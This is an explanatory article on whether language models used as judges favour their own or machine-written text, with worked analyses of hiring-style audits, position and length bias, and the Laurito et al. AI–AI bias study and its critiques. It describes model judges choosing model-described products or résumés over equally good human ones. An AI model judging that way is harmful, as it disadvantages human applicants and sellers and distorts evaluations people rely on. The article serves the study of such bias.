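# Do language models favour text written by language models? Self-preference, automated hiring and the question of bias against humans

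## What exactly is claimed when a model is said to prefer its own text?

People now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to evaluate text as well as write it. Self-preference is the tendency of a model to favour its own text when evaluating, beyond what the quality of the text warrants. Computer scientists noticed signs of it in 2023 while grading chatbots. The term has since come to cover two other findings as well, that models favour text from closely related models and that models in general favour machine-written text over human writing.

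Żatuchin (2026) argued in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* that the distinction matters in practice. If each model favours its own prose, tailoring a text to one model makes the others rate it lower, and a job applicant gains by guessing which one the employer uses. If all models share a preference for model-written text, the applicant can use any of them, and people who write without one are at a disadvantage nearly everywhere.

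### Language models as judges

In this field, a judge is a language model asked to choose between texts or score them. The writer model is the one that produced the text being judged. One model can do both jobs, with separate instructions for each.

The simplest task for a judge is to compare two texts. Two chatbots answer the same question, the judge picks the better answer, and after a few hundred questions the win rates give a ranking of chatbots. A judge can also score a single text, as when a teacher asks a model to mark an essay out of ten using a marking guide. Or it can rank a whole pool, as when a recruiter has 200 applications and time for ten interviews.

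A model usually ranks a pool by scoring each item or by comparing items in pairs, and the choice depends partly on how many requests each method needs. Scoring 200 applications takes 200 requests, while comparing every pair takes 19,900. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which gave the practice of using a model as a judge its usual name, points out how quickly the number of comparisons grows. It also notes that scoring can miss small differences between two good answers, and that scores may shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

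They used judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But some of that agreement would be expected by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and corrected for this. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a judge that matches people 85% of the time on the same set of questions scores about 0.48. A judge with that score could still have a substantial systematic bias.

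### One candidate, three texts

Suppose a bookkeeper named Ines is applying for a job. Model A, model B and Ines have each written a summary of her career, and all three summaries contain the same facts. Experienced recruiters who don't know who wrote which summary rate them equally good. Model A then acts as the judge and compares the summaries two at a time, and the experimenter repeats this for many candidates like Ines.

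If judge A's only bias is self-preference, it picks its own text over B's and over Ines's. It has no preference between B's text and Ines's, so each wins about half the time.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "AI–AI bias" in *AI–AI bias* for the tendency of language models in general to choose something described by a model over the same thing described by a person. A judge with only this bias picks A's text over Ines's as often as it picks B's text over Ines's, and it picks A's text over B's half the time.

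Same-family preference is a tendency to favour text from models of the same developer or lineage. With this preference, judge A would treat B's text like its own if B were a smaller model from A's developer, but would not favour B's text over Ines's if a rival company had built B.

| The judge's only lean | A's text against B's | A's text against Ines's | B's text against Ines's |
|---|---|---|---|
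| Self-preference | A's wins | A's wins | even |
| Same-family preference, B from a rival developer | A's wins | A's wins | even |
| Same-family preference, B from A's developer | even | A's wins | B's wins |
| AI–AI bias | even | A's wins | B's wins |

The middle column is the same in every row, so an experiment that only compares a judge's own text with a human's cannot tell these claims apart, however large the effect it finds. Adding text from a single model B is not enough either, because same-family preference looks the same as self-preference if B is from another family, and the same as AI–AI bias if B is from the judge's family. Distinguishing the claims requires comparing the judge's own text with text from a model in its family, a model from another family and a human.

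The claims can also all be true at once. Judge A might pick an unrelated model's text over Ines's 60% of the time, text from a model in its own family 66% of the time, and its own text 70% of the time. If the effects simply add up, AI–AI bias would account for ten points above an even split, family preference for six more and self-preference for another four.

In the example, the recruiters have declared the texts equally good. Real texts differ in quality, and A may simply write better than B. Having B judge the same texts helps test this. Suppose judge A picks its own text over B's 70% of the time. If that reflects quality alone, judge B, applying the same standard, should also pick A's text 70% of the time and its own 30%, so the two rates of choosing one's own text add up to 100%. If B instead picks its own text 45% of the time, the sum is 115%. A difference in quality cannot explain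 the extra 15 points, because it raises one rate by as much as it lowers the other. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) used this reasoning in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* and found sums above 100% for every pairing of their three judges. Ines has no model of her own to act as the second judge, so people have to fill that role. Laurito and colleagues accordingly speak of bias only where models choose the model-described item more often than human readers do.

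Published definitions are often looser than this. Panickssery and colleagues define self-preference as favouring one's own output over texts "from other LLMs and humans", which combines two columns of the table. All three of their judges favoured their own text most strongly when the alternative was human, as one would expect if some AI–AI bias were mixed in. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) lists "LLM Narcissism" as a preference for text from the judge's own model, but then explains it as a preference for the same model family. The preprint of *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) had the subtitle "Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content", although only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the texts and six of the eight judges were other models. The journal version refers instead to text "generated by large language models".

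"Prefer" here refers to how often a judge picks a text or how high a score it gives. Panickssery and colleagues state that they do not credit the models with any notion of themselves, and a judge can favour its own text without being able to recognise it as its own.

### Order and length

Judges also have biases unrelated to authorship, which can be mistaken for any of the preferences in the table. One is position bias, the tendency to choose the first or the second option regardless of its content. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of near-equal answers, then asked judges to compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 46%. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent in 24% of cases and chose whichever answer came first in three out of four. Some of this was a bias towards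 the label "Assistant A", since Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56% when the experimenters renamed the assistants.

If A's summary of Ines's career had always come first, a judge like Claude-v1 would have seemed strongly self-preferring. The standard precaution is therefore to show every pair twice, once in each order. This keeps position bias from creating a false preference, but position bias can still hide a real one. Laurito and colleagues give the arithmetic. If a judge picks the first option 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the model's text nine times out of ten in the other 20%, the model's text wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58 of the comparisons over both orders. The experimenter sees a mild 58% preference, although the judge would pick the model's text 90% of the time on content alone.

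Researchers choose different ways to treat pairs on which the verdict flips. Zheng and colleagues call them ties. Panickssery and colleagues average the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two options, and also report results with the flipped pairs removed. In their study, the verdict flipped on 25% of pairs for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Meta's Llama 2, so removing those pairs leaves only about one in nine of Llama 2's verdicts.

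Newer models are less affected by the order of the answers, but not uniformly. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that swapping the answers hardly changed their verdicts, though the instructions did tell the judges to ignore the order. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from one half, and found differences ranging from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 for the small Qwen 3 8B. The task seems to matter as much as the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points off in that test, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that it strongly favoured whichever summary came second. In one of the collections used for *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same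 position in both orders for 55.6% of the pairs. It is therefore risky to skip the swap because the judge is a recent model.

Length bias, which most papers call verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour the longer text even when the extra words add nothing. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding new information, and pasted the rephrased items in front of the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded answer higher 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

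This matters for AI–AI bias in particular, because models tend to write at length unless told otherwise. When Laurito and colleagues had models write abstracts for scientific papers, the abstracts were two to three times as long as the human ones. A judge that simply preferred long texts would have picked the models' abstracts every time and looked biased against people. The experimenters therefore told the models to aim for the word count of the human abstracts, which made the lengths roughly equal.

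Length bias has also shrunk. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 of their judges, although they used only one set of judging instructions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias varies between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may not work for another's.

### From chatbot grading to hiring

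Zheng and colleagues were also the first to name the suspected tendency of judges to favour their own answers. They called it "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology, though later authors mostly say "self-preference". Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. But GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the judges that did also favoured some other models. They concluded that this evidence was too thin to tell whether the bias existed. A controlled test was hard to build, they said, because one cannot easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality.

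The studies of 2024 made more progress by narrowing the task or adding human verdicts. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from two collections and then judge the summaries against each other and against human ones. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first released in 2024) used a public archive of 33,000 chatbot exchanges in which people had voted for the better of two answers. As judge, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its own answer, but 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other chatbot's. The comparison included no human-written answers, so the 52-point gap is relevant to self-preference and same-family preference but not to AI–AI bias.

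Self-preference matters beyond model rankings because people now use the same models on both sides of ordinary transactions. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) gives several examples: people polish social media posts with a model and platforms moderate them with one, and researchers polish papers with a model that may then be reviewed with a model's help. The paper tests the case of hiring, where applicants draft their résumés with language models and employers screen them with similar tools. Screening comes before the interview, so a good candidate whom the model marks down never reaches the stage at which somebody might have noticed the mistake.

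Hiring also suits experiments because two résumés can describe the same career. That makes it easy to build a matched pair, meaning two texts about the same person that differ only in who or what wrote them. Economists had long tested for discrimination by ethnicity or sex with correspondence audits, in which they send employers matched applications that differ in a single trait. Laurito and colleagues had modelled their experiments on those audits but had their judges choose among products, papers and films. Xu and colleagues returned to job applications, starting with 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI came into wide use. They had models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 write their own versions of each.

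## How are audits for hiring discrimination adapted to language models?

Researchers cannot tell from statistics on pay and unemployment whether employers discriminate, because employers know things about applicants that the statistics don't record. For example, two people with the same schooling and experience may have made different impressions on the person hiring. In a correspondence audit, the researcher invents the applicants and so knows everything the employer knows about them. If employers respond differently to résumés that differ only in a name, the name caused the difference.

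### The audits with names

The best-known American example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). The two economists sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They searched Massachusetts birth certificates for first names that were far more common among Black babies than white ones, or the reverse. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name, and dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not associate them with Black people.

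Most advertisements received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. A random draw gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding one. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, or about one in ten and one in fifteen. An extra year of work experience raised the chance of a callback by 0.4 percentage points, so a white-sounding name had the same effect as eight extra years of experience.

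Earlier audits had sent pairs of trained actors to interviews. Critics objected that no two people are alike in everything except race, and that the actors knew what the study was for. Neither objection applies to paper résumés with randomly assigned names. But Bertrand and Mullainathan list other weaknesses in the résumé method. It measures callbacks rather than job offers. Some employers may not infer race from a name, and others may infer social class. To check whether class affected the results, the researchers compared each name's callback rate with the education of mothers of children with that name, and found little relation.

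In *Evidence of ethnic discrimination in the Swedish labor market using experimental data*, Carlsson and Rooth (2007) found almost the same ratio in Sweden. Applications with Swedish-sounding names received fifty percent more callbacks than equally skilled ones with Middle Eastern-sounding names. According to their 2006 working paper, they sent two applications to each of 1,614 job openings, one under the name Erik, Karl or Lars and the other under Ali, Reza or Mohammed. Of the employers, 1,087 invited neither applicant, 240 invited both, 221 invited only the one with the Swedish name and 66 invited only the one with the Arabic name. The invitation rate was therefore 28.6% for the Swedish names and 19.0% for the Arabic ones.

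Their main measure, net discrimination, leaves out the employers who invited nobody:

(221 − 66) / (240 + 221 + 66) = 155 / 527 = 29%

The same surplus of 155 is 9.6% of all 1,614 openings. Both figures are correct, and which to use depends on whether rejecting both applicants counts as treating them equally.

### From a name to a way of writing

The smallest change to this design is to replace the employer with a language model. Xu and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment of this kind, in which Veldanda and colleagues repeated Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit with language models to look for bias by race, gender, political affiliation and other traits. The names on the résumés serve the same purpose as in the original audit.

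Language model judges are convenient to study because researchers can show them the same pair of texts in both orders and under several sets of instructions, without wasting recruiters' time. But each judge is only one employer, so even ten thousand verdicts from GPT-4 describe only GPT-4. Bertrand and Mullainathan's result describes a labour market because they sent résumés to over a thousand workplaces.

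Laurito and colleagues, who modelled their study on Carlsson and Rooth's, and Xu and colleagues, who modelled theirs on Bertrand and Mullainathan's, also changed the trait being tested from ethnicity to authorship. The marker had to change too, because nothing at the top of a résumé shows that a model wrote it, though the prose might. So the experimenter has a model write a new text from the same facts, instead of putting a new name on an existing text.

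Last, the callback is replaced by a forced choice. An employer can invite both applicants or neither, but the judge in these experiments has to pick one, which affects the numbers a good deal. In the Swedish data, 287 employers invited exactly one of the two applicants, and 77% of them chose the one with the Swedish name. If the other 1,327 had also been forced to choose and had chosen at random, the overall share would have been 55%. If they had leaned the same way as the 287, it would have been 77%.

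A forced choice measures how consistent a preference is, which may be very different from how strong it is. A judge that rates two summaries almost equally but always picks the one written by a model will look as biased as a judge that rates the human summary far lower. Bertrand and Mullainathan could express the value of a name in years of experience, but that comparison is not possible when both summaries describe the same career. An audit would have to vary the careers too to measure the strength of the preference in this way.

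The question put to the judge also matters. Laurito and colleagues asked which product to recommend, not which description was better written. This keeps the experiment close to a hiring audit, where an employer is supposed to assess the applicant and ignore the name. A judge asked to grade writing would have good reason to reward good writing. The distinction is less clear for scientific papers, as Laurito and colleagues concede in their 2024 preprint, because an abstract is also a sample of how the paper is written. A résumé summary probably falls somewhere between a product description and an abstract, since it is weak evidence that someone can keep accounts but better evidence that they can write reports.

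### Separating style from quality

Bertrand and Mullainathan could send out the same résumé under the name Emily or Lakisha. Style can't be changed separately in this way because, as Zheng and colleagues had noted, rewriting a text can also change its quality.

In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter responding to Laurito and colleagues, Yu (2025) raised this objection and a related one. Since the texts in the experiments are not labelled with their authors, the judges may be reacting to surface style rather than authorship itself. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accept that the results can be described this way. They answer that a judge which picks a product for the style of its description is still making a mistake, and that the mistake harms people just as much. This seems right for products, but the argument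 holds only if the style carries no real information about what is on offer.

Typing errors alone can change a language model's verdict on a text. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typing errors to texts and kept everything else the same. At a realistic error rate, this changed 1.2% of the verdicts of a judge from Google's Gemma family and 10.7% of those of a Llama judge. An experiment that compares unedited human writing with clean model output therefore varies typing errors as well as authorship.

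One way to approximate a name swap is to change the label that identifies a text's author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, so that the selections contained none of the models' own prose. The judges then rated these selections on a seven-point scale. The instructions labelled a selection as either the judge's own or another language model's, and the label was false half the time. Selections scored about 0.4 points higher under the "own" label, whichever model had made them. Without labels, and after allowing for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the eight judges that used enough of the scale to be informative showed no general self-preference.

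This is the cleanest design of the group, but it measures how a judge responds when told who the author is, and résumés do not usually come with that information. Experiments on unlabelled prose have to control for quality in some other way.

Xu and colleagues use a regression to predict the judge's choice in each pair. Its inputs are features a program can count, such as length, long words, pronouns, emotional tone and overlap with the rest of the résumé, plus a variable for whether the judge wrote the text. The coefficient on that last variable, β, is the preference that the countable features don't explain. Those features don't capture whether a sentence makes a good case for the candidate, so β may still partly reflect quality. It may also leave out some bias. If a judge favours its own text because it favours long words, controlling for long words removes part of what the experimenter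 wanted to measure.

Other researchers use tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics problems. If a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one, the quality of the answer cannot be the reason. However, a judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to mark it, and may pick its own wrong answer out of confusion. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore checked how the same judge treated other models' wrong answers to the same questions. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of beating the correct one, but it gave other models' wrong answers a chance 7.6 points higher, so the first figure is not evidence of self-preference. Llama 4 Scout did favour its own wrong answers, but by 6.5 points after this correction, compared with 35.3% before it. Across their reproductions of four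 earlier studies, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges being unsure which answer was correct.

That correction matters for any study that relies on answer keys. It is harder to apply to hiring, because there is no correct summary of a career. Studies of prose usually rely on the opinions of human readers instead.

### Two ways to measure the gap

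Wataoka et al. and Xu et al. took their measures from research on algorithmic fairness, where the usual question is whether a program treats groups such as men and women alike. Let S = 1 for a text that the judge wrote and S = 0 for the competing text. Let Y′ = 1 if the judge picks the text, and Y = 1 if people consider it the better of the two.

The statistical parity gap ignores what people think:

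P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0)

In a forced choice, a judge that picks its own text at a rate p picks the other text at a rate 1 − p, so the gap is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The gap is 0 if the judge picks both equally often and 1 if it always picks its own. A judge with a gap of 0.6 picks its own text 80% of the time and the other text 20% of the time, so it picks its own four times as often. Xu and colleagues would describe this judge as 60% more likely to pick its own text, which makes the preference sound much weaker than it is.

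The equal opportunity gap looks only at texts that people judged the better of their pair:

P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0, Y = 1)

The measure compares how often the judge picks the winning answer when it wrote that answer with how often it does so when someone else wrote it. Wataoka and colleagues publish the counts behind the 52-point gap they found for GPT-4 on chatbot answers that people had voted on.

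| | Voter preferred GPT-4's answer | Voter preferred the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 picked its own answer | 1,852 | 160 |
| GPT-4 picked the other answer | 108 | 118 |
| Total | 1,960 | 278 |

The agreement rates in the two columns are 1,852 / 1,960 = 0.945 and 118 / 278 = 0.425. The difference between them, 0.520, is the equal opportunity gap.

The same table gives very different results by other measures. GPT-4 picked its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs, or 89.9%, for a statistical parity gap of 0.80. Most of that gap reflects good answers, since the voters picked GPT-4's answer 87.6% of the time. Laurito and colleagues measure AI–AI bias by subtracting the human rate from the judge's rate, which gives an excess of only 2.3 percentage points here. The excess is small because GPT-4's 160 errors in its own favour and 108 against itself nearly cancel out over the whole collection.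 The 2.3 points are useful for estimating how far GPT-4 would inflate its own place in a ranking, but for a rival whose answer was better, it matters more that GPT-4 rejected 160 of the 278 such answers.

The term "equal opportunity" also refers to two different calculations. In their regression analysis, Xu and colleagues convert the coefficient β into a gap with the formula e^β/(1 + e^β) − 1/(1 + e^β), which gives 0 for β = 0 and about 0.5 for β = 1.1. This is again 2p − 1, with p adjusted for the features of the text. The calculation doesn't use human verdicts, so the resulting gap is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 0.520.

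### When human readers disagree

Laurito and colleagues compare model judges with human readers because people should also prefer model-written text if it is better. Their research assistants' preference for model-written descriptions is therefore a plausible upper limit on how much of the judges' preference could come from quality.

This works best when people and judges have opposite preferences, as they did for product descriptions in that study. When both prefer the model's text but the judge picks it more often, the excess is harder to interpret. Suppose that, for every product, six in ten readers prefer the model's description. A judge that always sides with the majority will pick the model's description every time, which is 40 points above the human rate, even though it is only following the readers.

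Differences in readers' taste can also distort the equal opportunity gap, particularly when one side usually wins. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with a rival's in 1,000 pairs, and one reader votes on each pair. In 900 pairs, nine in ten readers would prefer the judge's answer, and in the other 100, nine in ten would prefer the rival's. On average, the judge's answers get 810 + 10 = 820 votes and the rival's get 90 + 90 = 180. A judge that always sides with the majority of readers is as fair as a judge can be, but it agrees with 810 of the 820 votes for its own answers (99%) and only 90 of the 180 votes for the rival's (50%). The gap is 0.49, almost as large as GPT-4's.

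GPT-4 may still have been biased, but a gap of that size is weak evidence of bias when GPT-4 had won seven votes for every one it lost. By the same arithmetic, a fair judge whose answers usually lose would have a negative gap. Wataoka and colleagues found negative gaps for three small open models and interpreted them as a sign that those models underrate themselves. Having several readers vote on each pair would reduce the problem and also show which pairs were close.

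Readers with no preference pose a similar but smaller problem. In the preprint by Laurito and colleagues, people comparing paper abstracts chose GPT-3.5's version 114 times and the human one 100 times, and had no preference 35 times. The preprint reports that people chose the model's abstract 46% of the time, a share of all 249 answers. Excluding the undecided answers raises it to 53%, which is more comparable to the model judges' rates because those also exclude cases without a clear choice.

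The human baseline depends on who the readers are and what they can notice. Kulveit and colleagues say their conclusion holds only if the research assistants' opinions are taken as the truth, and they agree that larger and more varied groups should repeat the test. They also allow that models may be "superhuman" shoppers. If a model judge picks up real signs of quality that people miss, the test overstates AI–AI bias. The test understates it if fluent model prose sways people as well as models, because subtracting the human preference also removes the bias they share.

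## Do models choose what a model has described over what a person has described?

Laurito and colleagues showed language models two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item to choose. For consumer products, the models chose the item described by GPT-4 89% of the time on average, while people chose it 36% of the time. The gap between models and people was much smaller for scientific papers and films, and in one comparison there was no gap.

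The 2024 preprint covered products and papers, and used only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as writers. The 2025 journal article added films and used five models as both writers and judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B.

### How the experiment worked

The human texts were 109 product descriptions from an online shop, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and Wikipedia's plot summaries of 250 films. Each of the five models wrote its own version of every text, then judged each of the five versions against the human one. This gave 25 combinations of writer and judge for each kind of item.

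The writer models were given different source material for products, papers and films. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a plain list of features, without the sales prose, and the writer model worked from that list and the product's title. For papers, the writer model received the full text without the abstract. For films, it received only the title and year, so the plot had to come from its training. All the films came out before 2013, and the training data probably covered most of them, but the human and model summaries could still mention different events. The film texts are therefore the least well matched of the three sets.

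The judges were asked to choose between items, not texts. For products, in the preprint's wording, the judge was asked "what do you recommend choosing?" and told that the client wanted a single choice even if the products were more or less identical. For papers, it had to say which of two belonged in a literature review that had room for only one. For films, it had to recommend one to buy. The judge answered in its own words, and the experimenters used a second request to extract the choice, dropping any answer without a clear one. They gave the judge every pair twice, once in each order.

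### What the judges and the people chose

Human readers saw model-written texts only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the study can measure AI–AI bias as an excess over the human rate only for texts by those two models.

| Item and writer | Model judges chose the model's version | People chose the model's version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 |
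| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time and GPT-3.5's between 55% and 76%, so the product result doesn't depend on a single unusual judge. Żatuchin rebuilt the results from the study's public files to test whether the judges favoured their own model's text, and matched every published value. Across all 25 combinations, those values average 78% for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films.

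The model judges and the people both liked GPT-4's texts better than GPT-3.5's for all three kinds of item, though the people did so by only a point for films. The two groups disagreed about how either model compared with a human writer.

Sales talk may explain a little of the preference for GPT-3.5's descriptions, but none of the preference for GPT-4's. Laurito and colleagues first asked the models for a description that was "attractive to buyers", and the results read as overstated, so for the preprint they also tried instructions that asked only for a product listing. Averaged over the preprint's eight judges, the preference for GPT-4's descriptions stayed at 83% with the new instructions, while the preference for GPT-3.5's fell from 67% to 61%.

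The smallest of those eight judges, Qwen1.5-4B, had almost no preference, choosing the model's version between 50% and 56% of the time, whatever the item and whichever model wrote the description. The experimenters also tried four other small models but dropped them because they rarely gave a usable answer or nearly always chose the first option. So the preference is found in fairly capable models, at least among those of that period.

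### How far to trust the human figures

The human readers were 13 research assistants from an online job board, six for each kind of item. They didn't know who had written which text, and they could say they had no preference. Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary.

Six people is a very small sample. If they shared the work equally, replacing one of them with someone of the opposite taste could move the human rate by up to 17 points. That could close the gap for films and just about close the one for papers, but it falls far short of the 53-point gap for GPT-4's product descriptions.

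The preprint also included people's undecided answers in the total but excluded the judges', which lowers the human shares. The following shares are recalculated from the preprint's counts without people's undecided answers.

| Item and writer | Share of all human answers | Share of answers with a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 94 of 322 = 29% | 94 of 279 = 34% |
| Products, GPT-4 | 59 of 214 = 28% | 59 of 197 = 30% |
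| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 114 of 249 = 46% | 114 of 214 = 53% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 167 of 279 = 60% | 167 of 255 = 65% |

People still clearly preferred the human product descriptions. For papers, they chose each model's abstracts more often than the human ones, although the uncorrected 46% for GPT-3.5 can look like a preference for the human abstracts.

It is hard to tell whether the journal article has the same problem. Its 29% for GPT-3.5's product descriptions equals the preprint's uncorrected share, but its other figures for products and papers (36%, 49% and 61%) match neither column of the table, so the underlying answers must have changed too. If the article does count undecided answers in the total, and they were as common as in the preprint (8% to 14%), leaving them out would raise the human rates for GPT-4's texts from 36% to 39% for products and from 61% to 67% for papers. For GPT-3.5's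 abstracts, the human rate would rise from 49% to 57%, shrinking the gap with the judges' 60% from 11 points to 3.

Dropping the judges' unclear answers can also affect the results. Only about 6% of all answers were unclear, but some judges gave far more of them than others. Żatuchin found three runs in the files in which GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries. In the run with 22 unclear answers out of 500, it chose GPT-4's version in 54% of its clear answers. That share was 66% in the run with 94 unclear answers and 70% in the run with 142, and the 70% is the published figure. It would fall to 50% if unclear answers were counted in the total, as the preprint does for people.

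The product result still holds despite all of this, but the results for papers and films could become very small if the choices were counted differently or the readers were different.

### How position bias hides a preference

Position bias works in the other direction, as in the example from Laurito and colleagues of a judge that goes by position 80% of the time and so shows a preference of 58% instead of 90%. More generally, if a judge goes by position in a share *f* of the pairs and picks the model's text in a share *q* of the others, the model's text wins this share of the comparisons:

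f/2 + (1 − f) × q

The first term is there because a judge that always chooses the first text chooses the model's version in one order and the human's in the other.

The judge in this example goes by position in 80% of pairs. It would also pick the first text in half of the remaining pairs by chance, so its first-choice rate would be 90%. The highest first-choice rate that Laurito and colleagues publish for their judges is 73%, so the example exaggerates the problem somewhat.

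But a first-choice rate of 73%, roughly what Llama 3.1 70B showed when it judged GPT-4's product descriptions, can hide much of a judge's preference. It implies that Llama went by position in at least 46% of the pairs, because 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73. Those pairs add 23 points to GPT-4's share, so the share could be at most 23 + 54 = 77%, even if Llama picked GPT-4's description in every other pair. None of the five judges picked these descriptions less than 77% of the time. Assuming that both figures come from the same run, Llama picked GPT-4's description practically every time the order didn't decide its choice.

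This doesn't mean that Llama's real preference was close to 100%. A judge may well choose by position when it finds two texts hard to separate. If so, Llama's preference was weakest in the pairs it decided by position. Laurito and colleagues say only that the true figure in their example could be "as high as 90%".

Żatuchin could check 27 of the runs pair by pair. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the pairs in a run, with a median of 40%, and leaving those pairs out changed the judge's preference by about 15 points on average. Judges sometimes favoured the second text. In one run, GPT-3.5 chose the second film nine times out of ten. Because showing each pair in both orders pulls every rate towards 50%, the published gap for products is more likely to be too small than too large.

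### Why the product result counts as discrimination

Laurito and colleagues define discrimination as a pattern of choices that has real consequences and follows the identity of whoever is making the offer, but nothing else that matters to the choice. They argue roughly as follows that the judges discriminate. If a judge choosing between two descriptions of the same product keeps choosing the one a model wrote, either it treats the prose as evidence that the product is better, which is a bad inference, or it just prefers things described in such prose, which is not what the client asked for. The prose might carry some real sign of quality, but a competent human reader should then notice it too, and the research assistants tended to prefer the descriptions written by people.

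Neither choice is a mistake in this experiment, because the two products are identical and the judge must pick one with only the descriptions to decide by. A consistent preference can still do harm in such cases, as when an employer settles every tie between equally good applicants in favour of the one with the Swedish name. The experiment shows that judges favour a model's description when the products are the same. It never paired that description with a worse or more expensive product, so it doesn't show how large a difference in quality or price the description could outweigh.

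In the preprint, Laurito and colleagues called the evidence of discrimination clear for products but inconclusive for papers. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so GPT-4 may have written better ones. Judging a paper by the prose of its abstract is also less obviously a mistake than judging a product by the prose of its description.

The journal article treats papers as further evidence of bias because the judges preferred the models' abstracts more often than people did. But the figures had changed little since the preprint. People chose GPT-4's abstracts 61% of the time, up from 60%, and the judges' average rose from 73% to 78% with a partly different set of judges. Much of the gap could come from having only six human readers and from how undecided answers were treated, so the preprint's verdict on papers still seems right.

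### The letter and the reply

In a letter to the journal two months later, Yu argued that crowdsourced or amateur writing may look less polished than a model's even when the substance is the same, so the judges may have been choosing the more polished text. Yu suggested repeating the test with texts by expert writers.

Kulveit and colleagues answered that experts had typically written the product descriptions and the abstracts. Online sellers often hire professionals to write their descriptions, and researchers write their abstracts carefully. Wikipedia's volunteers are not professionals, but many other sites display their summaries, so a model's text would compete with those summaries in practice.

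This claim is about sellers in general, and nobody seems to have checked who wrote these 109 descriptions. The research assistants' choices are better evidence. In the preprint's counts, they chose the human product descriptions about twice as often as the models', which would be surprising if the human descriptions were clumsy. Yu's objection is stronger for films and for GPT-4's abstracts, where people leaned towards the model's version. The human film descriptions were also Wikipedia plot summaries, which aren't written to sell the film.

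Yu also asked whether the preference is a prejudice. Developers train models to communicate effectively, so a model that favours model-written text may just be favouring effective communication. If so, it is unclear whether to correct the judges or to give more people access to help from a model.

The reply is that the research assistants, on average, chose the models' texts less often than the model judges did. This seems a good answer for products. It is weaker where the assistants and the judges favoured the same source and differed only in how often they chose the model's text. Someone could instead reject human readers as the standard and say that models communicate better with other models, but that only restates the finding and doesn't help a person whose text is being judged by a model.

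Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible halo effect, in which an agreeable style makes the judge think better of the thing described. Some experiments that name the author suggest that this response to style is separate from how a model responds to knowing who wrote a text. To measure the effect of attribution, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 556 people and 13 models evaluate passages by the French novelist Raymond Queneau against versions by GPT-4, with and without labels. The result, as their title puts it, was that *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*. If knowing the author makes models favour human writers, then the judges of Laurito and colleagues probably did not choose the products GPT-4 had described out of a preference for model authors.

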